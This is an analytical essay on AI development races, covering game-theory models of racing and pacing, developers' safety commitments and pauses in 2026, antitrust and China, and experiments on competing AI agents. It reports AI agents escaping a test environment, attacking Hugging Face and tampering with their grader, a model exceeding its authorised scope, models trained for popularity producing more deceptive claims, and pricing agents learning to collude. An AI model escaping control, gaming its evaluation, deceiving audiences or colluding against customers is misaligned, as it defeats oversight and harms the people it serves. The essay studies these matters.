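Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose firms keep new models secret for six months before release, and the safety threshold rises at half racing speed. A firm that secretly starts to race then gains a lead worth three months of racing before its rival notices. The rival can race in response, but it can't catch up. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could remove the delay in detecting a race by reporting on unreleased models.

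This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model information increases the danger. The results differ because teams in that model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to cut corners. Teams that can keep adjusting can each make their own restraint depend on the other's.

Even then, more openness isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can't restart development once they stop, and assume the danger comes from developing AI, not using it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop at a definite point. If they learn of a stop only after a delay, they may race until disaster strikes.

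They then assume that a firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. A firm that can quickly detect a stop may prefer to let its rival stop first, since it loses little by waiting for confirmation. When trust is moderate, faster detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, though even faster detection restores it.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to calculate how much faster labs move in a race than they would under a common rule. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any lab destroys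 the value of every lab.

Suppose that if three AI labs avoid a catastrophe, each will be worth $100 billion and one will also win a $300 billion prize for leading the market. If the labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize and so has an expected value of $200 billion. Gan assumes that waiting costs each lab 0.25 per cent of its expected value a month, which here is $0.5 billion.

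Under a common rule, all three labs wait, so none falls behind. A month's delay is worthwhile if it makes survival at least 0.25 per cent more likely.

A lab that waits alone loses the same $0.5 billion and also falls a month behind. In Gan's main scenario, that delay lowers its chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. This second loss, the contest effect, is worth $5 billion.

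Waiting alone also does less for safety, because the other two labs carry on and the lab that waits creates only a third of the danger. Its delay protects all three labs, together worth $600 billion, but it counts only its own $200 billion. Gan calls this the *hazard externality*, meaning that each of *N* labs counts only 1/*N* of the harm its speed does to the industry.

The lab gives up $5.5 billion, or 2.75 per cent of what it expects to gain, and counts only a third of the benefit, so it will wait only if a month's delay by all three labs would make survival about 8.3 per cent more likely. The increase required under the common rule is one thirty-third of that.

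In general, let *r* be the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* the strength of the contest, and *π* now the prize's share of the industry's value. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^*κ*. The hurdle is *r* under a common rule and *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* in a race among *N* labs. With three labs, *r* = 0.25 per cent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent.

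In this scenario, the racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the risk is 5.8 per cent. Both risks are for labs that spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety. If they all spent 25 per cent, the risk would be 53.6 per cent in a race and 4.1 per cent under a common rule.

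These numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose them by judgement. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, then set the strength of the contest to the level that produced this behaviour. The model therefore gives no independent evidence that the contest between real labs is strong.

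A common rule reduces risk by less when the danger is smaller. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk, the rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario. The contest's share of the gap also falls, from 65 per cent in the main scenario to 44 per cent in the milder one. These shares are averages over the two orders in which one can remove the contest and the hazard externality.

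Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Gan's own figure is for a slightly different risk, that of a full-speed race. But if the risk is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest reproduces the behaviour Gan assumed. The losses from waiting and the hazard externality alone would then make labs spend more than half their computing power on capabilities.

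### Publishing everything

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule even without the rule. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. Because all labs would work from the same knowledge, a lab that did more research would bring forward every lab's arrival, and with it the shared danger. It could no longer get the whole benefit of its own speed while counting only a third of the harm.

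Removing only the contest would achieve somewhat less. If a lottery decided which lab won the prize but each lab kept its own findings, the race would take 55 months and carry a 12 per cent risk.

Real open releases fall short of this. If a lab publishes a finding six months late, it has a six-month head start, and some of the competition returns. If it keeps some research private, it has a reason to speed that research up. Developers of open-weight models often publish the finished model but not everything they learned while building it.

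Gan leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals would also use the findings. The model covers only catastrophes in which people lose control of AI or it fails disastrously, so the calculation doesn't count what criminals might do with published findings. The result is a good reason to question whether secrecy is always safer, but a weak argument for releasing any particular AI model.

### Comparing the remedies

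Gan's main scenario allows a rough comparison of several remedies.

| What happens | Computing power spent on capabilities | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab almost stops and the others respond | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All labs race but spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Two labs race instead of three | 11% | 53% |
| A common rule adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
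| A common rule has no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

Consolidation reduces the risk in most of these models. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation helps in some circumstances, and that giving firms more resources lowers the risk if there are few firms but raises it if there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry, because firms might cut safety work as well as speed. These models don't account for the political power that a merged company might gain, which is Carvalho's main worry.

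The models differ on how rivals would respond if one firm committed to slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. In Gan's scenario, rivals hardly react to a small slowdown, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller. Even a limit that makes one lab almost stop achieves only 27 per cent of what it would achieve if it bound all three labs.

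A government could also enter the race itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome, partly because private firms become more cautious in response. This depends on the project staying cautious, and a government that feared losing to another country might put speed first too.

Labs respond to safer technology by going faster, which offsets some of the benefit of audits. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so the labs in the model have as much reason to race as before. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would also raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 per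 cent. The risk would still fall by 21 percentage points, slightly more than if one lab almost stopped. But the Accord does not require labs to devote that much computing power to safety.

A *Pigouvian fee* charges people for the harm they do to others, like the tax on the bakery's smoke. In the dollar example, charging a lab about $5.3 billion for each month it brought its arrival forward would in principle slow the labs as much as the common rule. The fee would offset the $5 billion that a month's lead is worth and charge the lab for the harm it otherwise ignores. But to set the fee correctly, a regulator would need to know how much a lead is worth and how dangerous the research is.

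Kapelko proposes a voluntary scheme in which a regulator would help labs share data and computing power, charge them for the danger created by the resulting speedup, and spend the money on alignment research. As AGI became safer, Tan's range of values in which developers race at a loss would shrink and eventually disappear.

But alignment research can also make AI more capable. Work on understanding how models function, for example, can help people improve them as well as control them. Kapelko proves that if too much of the money ends up making AI more capable, collecting more can't make the scheme work. The scheme also speeds labs up at first, so it would do harm if the safety research came too late.

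A common rule does best in the table, but the version with no time limit reduces capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, which is nearly a ban. If the rule can add no more than a year, the risk is still 47 per cent. A lab that secretly broke the rule would gain a lead, so somebody has to check that every lab complies.

### Where the models could go wrong

Delay is useful only if safety improves in the meantime. Suppose future models carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each month of safety research removes a twelfth of the remaining risk, or about 1.7 percentage points in the first month. If the models already in use add 1 point of risk a month, waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk from future models has fallen to 10 per cent, a month of research removes only about 0.8 points, and it is better to go ahead. In Gan's model, even labs under a common rule would have no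 reason to slow down if safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time.

Customers may also pay for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If better sales made up half of that loss, the effect would be the same as doubling *μ*. With ten teams that know nobody's capability, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 4, the risk would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. If better sales made up all of the loss, teams would have no reason to skimp on safety. Customers would plausibly pay to avoid a coding agent that deletes their files. They are less likely to pay to avoid a danger that they can't see before they buy, or one that falls mostly on other people.

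The advantage of arriving first may be smaller than the models assume, since Google's early lead didn't last. If a month's head start raised a lab's odds half as much as in Gan's main scenario, racing labs would use 8 per cent of their computing power for capabilities and the risk would be 49 per cent instead of 75. So the evidence that rivals can catch up, which Goldstein and Salib use against fears of monopoly, also weakens the case that a race must be extremely fast. But developers act on what they believe, so a company that expects the next lead to be permanent will race even if all the earlier ones were temporary.

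Gan counts the danger only until the labs finish, assuming that advanced AI still under human control could help align its successors. If the danger continues after that, the total risk under the common rule is higher than 5.8 per cent. Racing wouldn't necessarily be safer, however, because safety researchers would have almost four times as long to learn before the slower labs finished.

The models also leave out most of the people affected. Gan's common rule is the one that would be best for the labs, without counting what customers would gain from better AI or what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. Finishing in 69 months instead of 18 means waiting more than four years longer for any medicines the AI might help discover. But in a catastrophe the public could lose far more than the labs, which could lose at most their own value. A rule designed for society as a whole could therefore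 call for a faster or slower pace than Gan's.

It would be risky to let the industry choose the rule for itself. Gan's model assumes that labs are patient because they lose only 3 per cent a year by waiting. If their investors wanted a return of 33 per cent a year instead, the same equations imply that the best rule for the labs would leave a 33 per cent risk of catastrophe, even if the labs did not compete.

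## What have AI developers done under competitive pressure?

If AI developers are in a race, we would expect them to drop safety promises that might slow them down, and to stop work only rarely unless their rivals stop too. Anthropic dropped such a promise in February 2026. Later that year, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work with no assurance that anyone else would do the same.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

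Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old version committed Anthropic to stop training any model that became capable enough, unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include this commitment.

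Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy attributes this split to competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. For example, it recommends that every developer of AI that could fully automate AI research protect its models even from thieves backed by powerful states. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security but does not guarantee the result.

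But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". No rival had overtaken it during a pause, so it was acting on what it expected rivals to do when it gave up the pledge. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

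Competition may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold. A company that must be certain its models are safe, but has no test that can establish this, will eventually have to stop even if it has no rivals. Competition is also a convenient excuse because it shifts the blame to others. Still, a company without rivals would lose much less by stopping, so it would find the old pledge easier to keep.

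The change was also smaller than it sounds. The research organisation GovAI had a "rather negative" first reaction, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguards already in place. Anthropic also promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and said it would match a rival's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same. It made some stricter commitments that apply only when it is confident that other developers are doing the same. That is a sensible strategy in a stag hunt, where caution is worthwhile only if the other side is cautious too.

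People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. An insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise its scaling policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless. Such distrust makes coordination harder, because a developer will only risk being cautious if it can believe its rivals' promises.

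OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and remain more careful than the other developer. The conditions are demanding, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

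### Stopping after an accident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

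Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks. OpenAI resumed the work and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic, which had seen similar but less severe incidents, announced in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

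A developer that cared only about profit might have made the same decisions, since reputation, liability and fear of regulation could each explain them. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's computers, which gave that company grounds to sue and politicians grounds to intervene. An agent that ignores the limits of its task is also hard to sell to a bank or a hospital.

The pauses show that a developer can stop for a few weeks without a common rule. But OpenAI stopped after an attack, when it was publicly known whose agents were responsible. Lawsuits and lost customers put much less pressure on a company over a danger that nobody has seen yet.

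### From a petition to a White House accord

AI company employees had petitioned for a slowdown by July, before their chief executives asked for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) adopted the slogan of the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and gave two reasons for acting now: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

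Amodei said that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

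An agreement among companies could break antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. Holland & Knight cite a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected that defence. Companies would face less legal risk if they paid for safety research together but each set its own timetable. In a footnote, Amodei suggested that some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

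The effect of an antitrust waiver would depend on its scope. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for joint work on safety standards, while Law360 describes a broad exemption that would let companies slow down together. Companies may already be free to do much of the work on safety standards. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for it than the debate suggests. A waiver for shared safety tests alone would do little to end a race, but letting companies agree on how fast to develop AI would permit the kind of coordination that antitrust law is most meant to prevent.

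Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk backed Amodei on the day his essay appeared. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) traces what followed. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued, alleging an illegal slowdown and seeking triple damages. Their complaint consists almost entirely of the executives' public statements. It cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, but it doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake.

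Axios reported that by 14 September, Trump administration officials also opposed the exemption, and Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September, Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord, but a company that slowed down still had no assurance that its rivals would do the same. At the end of November, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to the article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

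### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which called on Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Under the law he proposed, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block models that were too capable for their safeguards. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

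Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was still unsatisfactory. This delay is more informative than the summer pauses because, as he stresses in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), no accident or security breach had prompted it. According to a summary of his essay in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security, and over 100 more employees were following.

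Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic lost less than six weeks, though, because its smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, cites an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if all work stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress in the next twelve months as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the previous year's pace.

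Anthropic's rivals don't seem to have waited for it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show how much Anthropic was risking if nobody followed, but not how Google would respond to the delay, because they came before Amodei announced it.

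Amodei believes that competition can also make developers safer, which he calls a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. This is plausible in an industry that competes fiercely for staff, though the only evidence he offers is his own experience. This pressure works only for practices that job candidates know and care about.

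Amodei admits that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt safer practices. If even the best practices are still inadequate, as thezvi believes, the improvement in safety doesn't justify the faster race.

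### A way out of the race, or a cartel?

Amodei's supporters can see his request as a sincere attempt to escape a coordination failure. Critics on the left and right think the companies are asking for protection from competition.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would stifle new companies, while Anthropic could easily afford them. It also questions how independent the evaluators would be. One evaluator, METR, says it takes no money from AI companies, but it gets some from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister. Another evaluator, Accenture, is a consultancy that is to receive $1 billion from Anthropic over five years.

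*Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, argues that Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to impose them on its competitors, which turns a cost it already bears into a cost for everyone. Il Foglio says Amodei plays both parts in what the economist Bruce Yandle called an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists want to ban Sunday alcohol sales on principle and bootleggers want the ban because it removes their legal competitors.

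Like Hanley and Rao, Karpf (2026) objects from the left in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure creates a dangerous race. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning, and he doesn't want the winner to decide how fast everyone else may go. His objection is compatible with a limit on the pace of AI development, as long as someone other than the winner sets it.

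When AI companies ask for less competition, it is hard to tell whether they are sincere or self-serving, because they would make the same request either way. Looking at what they have risked and what they stand to gain helps.

Some of Amodei's proposals would be odd if he wanted regulation to protect Anthropic from competitors. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every regulation. Established companies normally prefer a single national law and protection from lawsuits. Anthropic also delayed its own model before any law delayed its rivals' models, and the public appeal for coordination was part of the reason it was sued.

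The effect on smaller rivals depends on which companies the rules cover. In September Amodei wanted them to apply to all frontier companies in the United States, and the February policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. If only the leaders had to slow down, cheaper followers could catch up, which a cartel would try to prevent. Sacks's complaint about the makers of small custom models would then be much weaker. But a start-up that reached the frontier would face the full burden of the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

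Anthropic may also have gained from its restraint. It had raised $81 billion in a public share sale less than two weeks before the November essay, and its share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day the essay appeared. If investors had thought the delay was very costly, the price should have fallen. They may have expected Congress to slow down Anthropic's rivals too, which would fit the cartel theory. They may also have been pleased that the company was taking fewer risks, or bought for some unrelated reason. The shares had been volatile since the listing, so one day's trading is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

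According to thezvi, AI companies have not given independent evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. A company that sincerely wanted to escape a race would have a strong reason to accept the risk to its secrets, since its rivals will only slow down if they can check that it has slowed down too.

The accusation that AI companies are forming a cartel is much stronger when they seek an antitrust exemption than when they seek a law. An exemption would let the companies decide how slowly to go, and they might use the same meetings to agree on other matters, such as prices. Under a law, officials would set the limit, and the companies would still have to compete on price. A company can propose a good law for selfish reasons. For example, a bakery that produces little smoke might support a smoke tax because its rivals would pay more, but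 the tax should still be judged by how much harm it prevents.

### Would China take the lead?

Many people expect that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would keep their pace and overtake them. This worry is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a complete pause. He would like an extra year or two for safety research, but he thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

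His answer is to slow China down as well. He wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, an end to China's remote use of foreign data centres, and better protection against theft. He also wants a crackdown on *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese labs move quickly partly because they can learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked and avoid expensive mistakes. It estimates that Chinese labs are 6 or 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them.

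The effect of a slowdown depends on how American companies slow down. If they keep developing at full speed but test each model for an extra six months before releasing it, Chinese labs also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap may hardly change. This works only if the companies can keep their unreleased models secret. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it, according to the article. Each further improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computers falls behind by less than one might expect.

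If American labs worked at half speed for a year, they would end it six months behind where they would otherwise have been. Chinese labs would close nearly all of the American lead if they kept their present speed, but some of it would survive if they slowed down because they had less to copy. Nobody has observed how fast Chinese labs would advance with no one ahead of them, so we can't be sure which outcome is closer to the truth.

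The reply is therefore convincing for delays of a few months but not for much longer ones. Gan's common rule without a time limit would delay the finish by 51 months, several times the largest of these estimates of the American lead. A rule that caused such a long delay would require China to take part, or export controls that held China back for years.

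## How do AI agents behave when they compete with one another?

Once a developer releases a model, customers can use it to sell, bid and bargain against other people's agents. Researchers have studied such competition in simulated shops, elections and development races. In these experiments, competition failed in two opposite ways. Agents that had to win over an audience often made more false claims, while agents that set prices often stopped competing and kept prices high.

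### Winning customers with false claims

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences and then checked whether the models had become less honest. (The title alludes to *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander's essay about destructive competition.)

El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories, with two versions of each. A third model played twenty people with different life stories, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience had chosen. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the comments. They told the models to be truthful, but the training rewarded only popularity. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false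 or harmful content.

El and Zou, in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, report 6.3 per cent more sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, 4.9 per cent more votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and 7.5 per cent more engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so the sales figure means that the trained model beat the untrained one in 56.3 per cent of comparisons. The harms are relative increases from fairly low rates.

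| Type of message | Share with false claims before training | Share after training | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Campaign statements | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |

In the sales test, trained models wrote about three more misleading pitches per thousand than untrained models. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the two groups had exactly the same rate. The social media result is much stronger. Trained models wrote about 31 more false posts per thousand, and every check gave similar figures.

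Two of the headline pairs of gains and harms also combine results from different trained models. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales came from a version of Llama whose misleading pitches rose by only 5.7 per cent. The election gain came from Llama and the election harm from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model. When Llama was trained to write more popular social media posts, its rate of disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, so a model can become more popular without spreading more disinformation.

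The simulated customers predicted well which pitches real people would like. In a test with human readers, the trained Llama's pitch won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same as in the simulation. But these readers only said which description made them more likely to buy. One trained model wrote that a watch case was soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A real buyer who received a hard plastic case could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims in this way.

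The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches again became more common on average, but election disinformation didn't. The incentive to deceive is probably greatest where people can't check a claim before they act on it and can't undo the decision afterwards, as when they vote.

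If people let AI agents shop for them, a simulated audience becomes fairly realistic, because a seller's agent would be trying to persuade another model. Sharp and colleagues suggest that consumers' agents could compare products and flag deceptive prices, but warn that companies' agents could use manipulative sales tactics faster and on a larger scale than any human sales team.

### Learning not to undercut

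Sellers deceive customers when there is too much competition, because they will do anything to win the sale. Collusion is the opposite problem, in which sellers compete too little because they stop trying to take customers from each other. The risk with pricing software is that it might learn to collude without anyone telling it to.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a learning algorithm that arrives at a rule like this: punish a price cut for one period, then cooperate again. Such a rule can make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price and $600 a day at a low price, and a station that undercuts the other earns $1,300 that day. If the rival never responds, undercutting is profitable. But if the rival also charges the low price the next day, both earn $600 before returning to the high price. The station that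 undercut gains $300 on the first day and loses $400 on the second, leaving it $100 worse off.

The algorithm in most of these experiments is *Q-learning*, which works by trial and error:

1. The algorithm keeps a table. For every pair of prices that the two sellers might have charged last time, the table lists the long-run profit it expects from each price it could charge next.
2. At first it tries prices at random. After each period it corrects one entry in the table. In the standard experiment, the new entry is 85 per cent of the old one plus 15 per cent of what the latest result suggests, which is the profit just earned plus 0.95 times the best entry for the new situation.
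3. Over time, both algorithms experiment less, so each one's reactions become more predictable. If low prices usually lead the rival to cut its price too, the entries for undercutting fall.
4. Both algorithms may then settle on a high price, although they have never exchanged a message.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing algorithms can learn to charge more than the competitive price in a simulated market with two sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms. The product costs 1 to make, and competing sellers would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.93. The algorithms settled at about 1.77 on average, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

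Calvano and colleagues had also forced one algorithm to undercut for a single period. The rival cut its price and then both prices recovered, which they interpreted as punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same pattern in nearly every pair, but they doubt that it is punishment. When they forced an algorithm to *raise* its price, the rival usually cut its own price just as it had after an undercut. That response is hard to explain as a punishment meant to stop undercutting.

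The researchers then calculated the best possible response to each algorithm. A single forced undercut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best plan for deviating raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Prices stayed high because the algorithms never found this plan. When the researchers paired algorithms that had trained with different partners, without letting them learn any further, the price increase shrank by 80 per cent. Customers of the original pairs would have overpaid regardless of why prices stayed high, but the cause matters for predicting whether a cleverer competitor would bring prices down.

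Q-learning is also very slow, taking about a million periods to settle, or 114 years if prices change every hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern algorithm that could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, a little under six years of hourly prices. In 36 per cent of his tests, undercutting for one period wasn't profitable. Checking only one-period undercuts could miss a longer deviation that is profitable, as it did with Q-learning. But where no punishment supported high prices, Frick found that deviating typically gained only hundredths of a per cent.

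The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which Assad and colleagues studied in a 2024 paper. Frick reports that a station's margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had also adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly when it alone had adopted one, as one would expect if the algorithms stopped competing with one another. The increase took a couple of years, about as long as human sellers took to learn to collude in another study Frick cites, so we can't tell from the timing whether the software learned to collude or the managers who supervised it did.

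### Language models set prices

Language models can arrive at high prices without years of practice in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, which would take less than a fortnight if prices were set hourly. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

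A small change in the wording of the agents' instructions made a large difference. Agents reminded not to undermine profitability earned total profits close to those of a monopoly. Agents told that lower prices usually increase sales charged less, though their prices were still above the competitive level.

The agents sometimes warned in their notes against starting a price war. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the games, replaced an agent's notes with such a warning, and let it choose again, it set a higher price. In an updated version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2. They also mention that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI for pricing.

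In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether prices stay high when sellers differ or when there are more of them. They used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and told the "patient" ones to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
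| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

A market with five sellers was almost competitive, but going from two sellers to three reduced competition. Customers didn't benefit when the sellers differed in ability, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Sellers with different goals or information had more trouble keeping prices high, which is a reason to worry if competing shops all buy the same pricing agent with the same settings.

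Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied agents selling identical products to customers who all buy from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw their rival's past prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. But agents that received only a summary of past results and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

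Language models can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them, as agents did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when they chose how much of several products to sell.

Adding sellers to a market can reduce collusion but make deception worse. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were much lower with four or five sellers than with two or three. But with more sellers, each has to compete harder for customers, and El and Zou's training imitates that pressure. A regulator who brings several new sellers into a market may therefore have to monitor what they say about their products.

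### A race between language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had people play a simple race between AI companies, with the payoffs mentioned earlier. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

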